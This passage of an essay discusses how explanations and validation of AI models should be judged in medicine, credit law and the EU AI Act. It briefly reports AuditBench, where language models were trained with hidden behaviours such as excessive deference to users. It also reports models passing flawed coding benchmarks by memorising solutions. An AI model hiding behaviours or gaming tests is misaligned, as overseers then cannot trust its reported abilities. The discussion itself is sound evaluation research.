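The model might also have been wrong to use ethnicity, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Its explanation would look the same whether it was right or wrong, so the doctor can find out only by investigating. She can use the explanation to decide what to investigate, which may be valuable when she has an afternoon to read about genetics but much less so when a patient is struggling to breathe.

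Lim and colleagues also consider an objection based on a model that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton. This explanation may describe the model accurately, but nobody can tell whether liking badminton is a sign of something relevant, such as fitness, or an accident of the training data. Lim and colleagues reply that developers should design explanations to show why a factor is relevant, and that doctors need training in how to use them. They see Jabbour and colleagues' result as another reason for better design and training. That view is reasonable, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether better design or training would have prevented the harm.

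A hospital could instead have a language model write a medical justification for each recommendation, whether or not the justification matched how the first model had reached that recommendation. Lim and colleagues compare such a program to a skilled orator hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions. Because the orator can defend bad decisions as well as good ones, a good defence is little evidence that the decision was right.

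Their main claim is that doctors who engage with a model's reasons become more skilful over time. The experiments hardly test this, because most involve short tasks. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw only six patients with a model's help. Over a year, a radiologist might learn which heat maps accompany mistakes, or she might just as easily stop looking at them. The short studies are good evidence that supplying an explanation doesn't by itself make people better at catching errors, but they can't show what practice and feedback would achieve.

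### A team's record as evidence

Patients usually receive a decision from a doctor who has used a model, so Ferrario and colleagues apply computational reliabilism to the doctor and model together. On their view, a patient is justified in believing the result if the way the two work together is reliable. One indicator of this is complementarity, which means that the pair has a lower error rate than either the doctor or the model alone.

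Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a model never makes a mistake, no doctor can improve on it, but a doctor who always accepts its output will be perfectly reliable. And if a doctor is wrong 45% of the time, a model 40% and the two together 38%, the pair achieves complementarity but is still unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues accept both points and so treat complementarity as one piece of evidence among several, alongside validation, training and monitoring.

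They also propose subtracting the cost of working together from the benefit:

net gain = min(*L*ᴴ, *L*ᴬ) − *L*ᵀ − λ*c*

Here *L*ᴴ, *L*ᴬ and *L*ᵀ are the error rates of the human, the AI and the team, *c* is the extra time or other resources the team needs, and λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of *c*. For the beer reviews, the error rate fell by 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.05. If an institution wanted an improvement of at least 0.02 for each extra minute per case, the collaboration would be worthwhile if it took two extra minutes but not if it took three.

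Testing for complementarity is useful when a hospital is deciding whether to keep both the doctor and the model. It is less clear what complementarity adds to a patient's justification for believing her diagnosis. Once she knows that her doctor and the model together are wrong in 11% of cases like hers, learning that the model alone would be wrong in 16% doesn't make the diagnosis any more likely to be true.

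Complementarity could matter to a patient if it shows that her doctor catches the model's mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues describe Jack, a mathematics student who uses an unreliable language model but checks its steps against his textbooks and often repairs its errors. His friend Lloyd has some reason to accept the answers because Jack has a record of catching mistakes. But the overall error rate of a person working with a model doesn't directly show how well the person catches the model's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people given explanations outperformed both the model and people working alone, even on the tasks where explanations made them worse at catching the model's mistakes. To know whether her doctor catches mistakes as Jack does, a patient would need the doctor's record with the model on the cases the model got wrong.

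## How should models be evaluated when explanations are required?

Some laws require organisations to explain what their models do. One rule may be meant to help a rejected customer dispute a decision, and another to help a doctor notice when a model is wrong. An explanation that serves the first purpose may be useless for the second, so anyone who evaluates a model against a rule has to know what the rule is for.

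### A telephone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman called CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the company told her nothing more. The information it had given her also seemed to be false, since it showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment had treated her as unable to pay the €10 a month.

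The Court ruled that CK may demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggests telling people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The right is mainly meant to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

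The words "actually applied" mean that the company must make a true claim about its model. The ruling does not require evidence that people with CK's profile fail to pay their bills. CK can check that her personal data are correct, but a company with correct data and a useless model could still comply.

CK also needs a way to tell whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over a year. Anyone with that list and the underlying data could test the explanation's faithfulness directly by checking whether the formula reproduced the scores. But the list might reveal other people's data or trade secrets. The Court therefore ruled that the company must give such protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how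 much CK may see. The explanation can then be checked by someone who doesn't share the company's interest in a convenient one.

The right also applies beyond the company that makes the final decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness (listed in Annex III) and many medical devices (covered through Annex I).

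Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its outputs, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding it. Article 86 gives people seriously harmed by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right applies even when a human made the decision with the system's help.

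*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, mainly because technical standards were late. The articles will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The law firm Reed Smith confirms that medical devices keep their high-risk status and have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, because the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The most natural reading is that people can't use Article 86 before then, though a court may have to settle the matter. Article 86 also covers only Annex III systems, so a person refused a loan will have a right that a patient misdiagnosed with the help of an AI medical device usually won't. The exception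 is a device that also falls under Annex III, as emergency triage systems do.

### Two American rules

Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device under American law. Among other conditions, doctors must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if doctors can review its reasons. If software isn't exempt, its manufacturer may have to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective. The agency issued new guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

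This makes explanation and validation partial substitutes. A developer who gives doctors reasons they can review can avoid proving to the regulator that the recommendations are right. The arrangement depends on doctors catching bad recommendations when they can see the reasons, and experiments with clinicians give little evidence that they do.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the lender's specific reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, those reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who barely passed or with the average for all applicants.

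| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Credit history | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Income is the main reason under the first comparison, where it falls 10 points short and credit history falls 5 short, but credit history is the main reason under the second, where it falls 15 points short and income 5. Both answers describe the scoring system correctly, just as two feature attributions can be correct relative to different baselines. But two lenders with identical models could give an applicant different advice about what to improve.

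| Rule | Does it require evidence that outputs are true? | Does it give grounds for contesting them? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | No, though people can check their own data | Yes, for the person affected | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, as accuracy figures | Only for the organisation using the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
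| AI Act, Article 14 | No, but it helps overseers detect errors | Yes, for the overseer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for the person affected | Formally in force, but probably unusable until December 2027 |
| US exemption for software that advises doctors | No | Yes, for the doctor | In force |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | No | Yes, for the applicant | In force |

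Most of these rules are about contesting a decision, and a company could satisfy them with a model that is often wrong. Other duties partly address this problem, such as Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. None of the rules in the table requires evidence for a world claim.

### Three levels and three tests

The laws don't specify how to judge whether an explanation is good enough. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. The most demanding uses real tasks and experts, for example by having doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations. The next gives ordinary people simpler tasks, such as predicting a model's output. The least demanding involves no people, and researchers calculate a proxy for explanation quality, such as the depth of a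 decision tree.

Results from a simpler evaluation matter only if they predict results from a more demanding one, and they may not. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a short formula helped people predict the model's output, which is a simple task, but did not help them correct its mistakes.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, propose judging an explanation by three properties. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's outputs match the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

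The first two properties correspond to prediction claims and model claims, but relevance doesn't test world claims. For example, if an accurate model relies on the wrong gene, the model and a faithful explanation of it could do well on all three properties and still mislead a biologist about the cause of a disease.

Neither framework sets a minimum acceptable score. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) examined 15 earlier surveys and found eleven measurable criteria. Four were widely accepted: the model's performance, the explanation's faithfulness, users' satisfaction, and "appropriate trust", meaning users' ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones and act accordingly. It found no threshold for an acceptable result on any criterion. A researcher can therefore show that one explanation method is better than another,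 but a hospital deciding whether to use either must set its own minimum.

### Benchmarks for explanation methods

Faithfulness is hard to score because researchers rarely know what a model computes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) deleted the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Several popular methods, including gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

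This test can give a faithful method a low score, though. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from lettering at the edge of an X-ray, and the method correctly ranks the lettering as most important. If researchers delete the lettering and retrain the network, it may learn to use the lungs instead and stay just as accurate. The drop in accuracy measures how much the deleted pixels contributed to what any network could learn from the images, not how much the original network used them.

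Later benchmarks for mechanistic methods rely more on interventions and planted behaviour. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested how well such methods find where a language model represents a given intermediate step. A method trained with labelled examples of the step did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's ordinary units. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures and found that improvements on the usual proxy scores didn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

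*AuditBench* (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not help the agent find the behaviours. The same problem arose with the apartment prices, where the investigators were human. Testing a tool alone would not detect this problem, because a tool can reveal useful evidence that its user doesn't ask for or doesn't know how to interpret.

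### High scores for false explanations

The information that Dun & Bradstreet first gave CK would have done well on several common criteria. It was short and easy to understand, and most people would be pleased to learn that they have very good credit. Its only serious fault was that it apparently didn't describe the assessment that had lost her the contract.

Reader satisfaction and agreement with experts measure whether an explanation matches what its readers expect. A program can learn those expectations without access to the model it is supposed to explain. Suppose a hospital scores two explanation methods from 0 to 100 on three criteria and averages each method's scores.

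| Explanation method | Doctors' satisfaction | Agreement with doctors' own reasons | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a convincing medical rationale | 95 | 90 | 10 | 65 |
| Reports what the model relied on | 60 | 35 | 90 | 62 |

The hospital would choose the first method, although its explanations are nearly always wrong about the model. The second method gets a low score for agreement partly because the model relies on things that doctors wouldn't, which is what the hospital most needs to know. It would be better to reject any method below a minimum level of faithfulness, and then compare the rest for clarity.

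Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce misplaced confidence, and object to evaluations that treat users' satisfaction as trust. Measuring what people do is better but still limited. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a person may accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence or because the answer sounded confident. A test needs enough wrong answers to distinguish these cases.

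Karnatak and colleagues would instead evaluate whether a system gives its user adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, check it, contest it or set it aside. They acknowledge that their proposal is a set of principles, not yet a measuring instrument.

### When the accuracy score is wrong

Accuracy figures need the same scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. A model solves a problem if its code passes the problem's tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software developers screened an older benchmark for faulty problems.

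In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that always wrote correct code could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that had memorized the published solution could pass a flawed test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in 2026 it also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set.

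The two faults call for different evidence. Auditors found the bad tests by reading them and the answers those tests rejected, without learning how any model worked. But whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer is a question about the model. This model claim affects how far a score supports prediction claims, because remembered answers give little reason to expect success on a new problem.

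Accuracy scores for medical models can be misleading in two ways. A hospital's records may label some patients with a disease they didn't have, and a model may score well because some of the test patients were also in its training data. A hospital that asks only for an accuracy figure wouldn't discover either problem.

### Evidence goes out of date

Even a sound score describes one version of a model at one time. Hatherley gives examples of how the cases can change while the model stays the same. A hospital may replace its records software, wealthier people may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to seek a test.

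Developers often respond by retraining the model, but the new version may not be better for every patient. Hatherley cites findings that adding data can lower accuracy overall or for the worst-served group, and that just changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals retrain their copies separately, a doctor who works at both may enter the same symptoms and get two different diagnoses.

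An improvement in a model's overall score can hide many new mistakes. A new version that is right for 920 of 1,000 patients, up from 900, may still be wrong for many patients the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 40. Those 40 are especially dangerous because doctors have learned to trust the model in such cases. Hatherley reports that updates have sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models until users learned how the new version behaved. Before accepting an update, a hospital should therefore ask for this whole table as well as the two accuracy figures.

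After an update, the hospital has to measure the model's accuracy again and repeat any tests of how it reaches its outputs, since an explanation of the old version may not hold for the new one. But if researchers used the old version to form a hypothesis about a disease and then confirmed that hypothesis in a laboratory, replacing the model doesn't weaken their result.

Regulators have begun to allow for updates. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, high-risk systems on the market before the new dates can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. It is less clear how this applies when a developer keeps the design but retrains the model on data from new patients, which may change its outputs just as much. In the United States, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance if the plan describes what will change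 and how the manufacturer will test it.

### A sepsis model

Hospitals use models to warn doctors early of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Some of these models have performed much worse than their developers claimed. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it issued alerts for 18% of all stays.

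Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 develop sepsis. The model issues an alert for 400 of the 500 and for 950 of the other 9,500, so it classifies 8,950 patients correctly, or 89.5%. A program that never issued an alert would classify 95% correctly while missing every case of sepsis, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

The model's detection rate of 80%, or 400 of 500 sepsis cases, is more informative but still misleading. Suppose doctors had already suspected sepsis in 300 of the 500 patients and ordered antibiotics. The model issued an alert for 290 of them, perhaps because the antibiotic order was one of its inputs. Among the other 200, whose sepsis nobody had yet suspected, it caught only 110, or 55%. The hospital needs this second figure because a warning is most useful for these patients.

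The hospital might use the model to support three quite different claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that doesn't suffice | What would withdraw acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction claim: "This patient is developing sepsis" | Results for recent patients at this hospital, counting only alerts that came before a doctor suspected sepsis, with separate figures for important groups | Overall accuracy; the developer's results from other hospitals; a sensible-looking explanation | Early detection falls below an agreed minimum, false alarms exceed an agreed maximum, or the hospital changes its model or records system without a new test |
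| Model claim: "The alert was due to her fast breathing, not the antibiotic order" | Changing each entry and seeing whether the score responds as claimed, including in combination with related entries | Doctors' agreement that fast breathing is a good reason; high accuracy; one attribution score | The score doesn't respond as claimed, or developers retrain the model |
| World claim: "Low platelet counts contribute to organ damage in sepsis" | Experiments that change platelet counts, together with evidence of how platelets could affect the organs | A faithful explanation showing that the model relies on platelet counts; the same correlation at other hospitals | Good experiments find no effect, or show that something else causes both the low counts and the damage |

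The evidence in the first row concerns a group of patients, so it supports only limited confidence in any one alert. Of the 1,350 patients with alerts, 400 (about 30%) developed sepsis. An alert therefore gives a doctor good reason to examine her patient, but not to conclude that the patient has sepsis.

The claim about the world needs two kinds of evidence. Mattioli and Pelillo discuss philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that causal claims in medicine require both a correlation and a mechanism that could produce it. The sepsis model could provide at most the correlation.

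None of the three claims shows that using the model saves lives. Doctors might ignore the alerts, or neglect other patients while answering the 950 false ones. To find out, the hospital could introduce the model to its wards in random order and compare deaths on wards with and without it. Fewer deaths on the wards with the model would be strong evidence for using it, even if nobody could explain its alerts.

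### Explanation everywhere, or validation alone?

Some researchers in explainable AI have recently supported relying on validation alone. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and several dozen colleagues from universities and technology companies propose to stop explaining opaque models to users after training. They want experts in each field to test models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the models that pass.

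Part of their argument is that, by definition, an opaque model would no longer be opaque if a second model were completely faithful to it, so any explanation of an opaque model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Like Rudin's similar argument, this overlooks explanations that are incomplete but true. For example, CK could have used one sentence stating which change in her data would have reversed the decision, and an authority could have checked it by running the model.

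A better argument for validation is that rejecting a more accurate model can harm patients. Suppose 1,000 patients a year at a hospital develop sepsis before any doctor suspects it. The opaque model catches 55% of these cases early and the best interpretable model catches 45%, with the same number of false alarms. Banning opaque models would then mean 100 fewer early warnings a year. If an early warning saves one in 20 of these patients, five more people would die each year.

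The comparison assumes that the opaque model keeps working. Suppose a change in the records system cuts its early detection rate to 25% but doesn't affect the interpretable model. The opaque model's rate is then 20 percentage points lower than the interpretable model's, instead of the usual 10 points higher. Over a year, the opaque model is still the better choice if the hospital notices the failure and fixes it within four months. A hospital that checks its results every month should be able to do that, but one that relies on a three-year-old certificate may not.

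Supporters of explanation care about qualities that these numbers don't measure. Mattioli and Pelillo describe Christian Herzog's view that trust can't rest on accuracy alone and also needs justification, transparency and accountability. Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations in medicine to meet scientific standards, so they must be testable and tied to hypotheses about causes. That standard is reasonable for a researcher who wants to learn about sepsis from the model, but it could do harm in a ward that only needs to know which patient to examine next, because the model that saves the most lives may be one that nobody can explain in this way.

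Validation alone is least adequate in a case like CK's. Even if the company's scores were right about 95% of people, that figure would not have helped her show that she was among the other 5%. She might have known of a relevant error in the model's data, such as a wrong address, but she could use this only if she knew that her address had affected her score. By contrast, when an alert flags a patient for suspected sepsis, her doctor can examine her and order a blood test within the hour, whether or not anyone can explain the alert.

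Requiring an explanation for every output can also make evaluation worse. If nobody tests the explanations, the easiest way for a hospital to comply is to generate plausible text. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring explanations only where someone will use them to contest a decision or look for errors, along with evidence that they are faithful enough for that use. For the sepsis model, the hospital could accept an opaque design based on monthly results and a trial on its wards, but keep testing interpretable models on the same patients to learn how many early warnings it would lose by switching.
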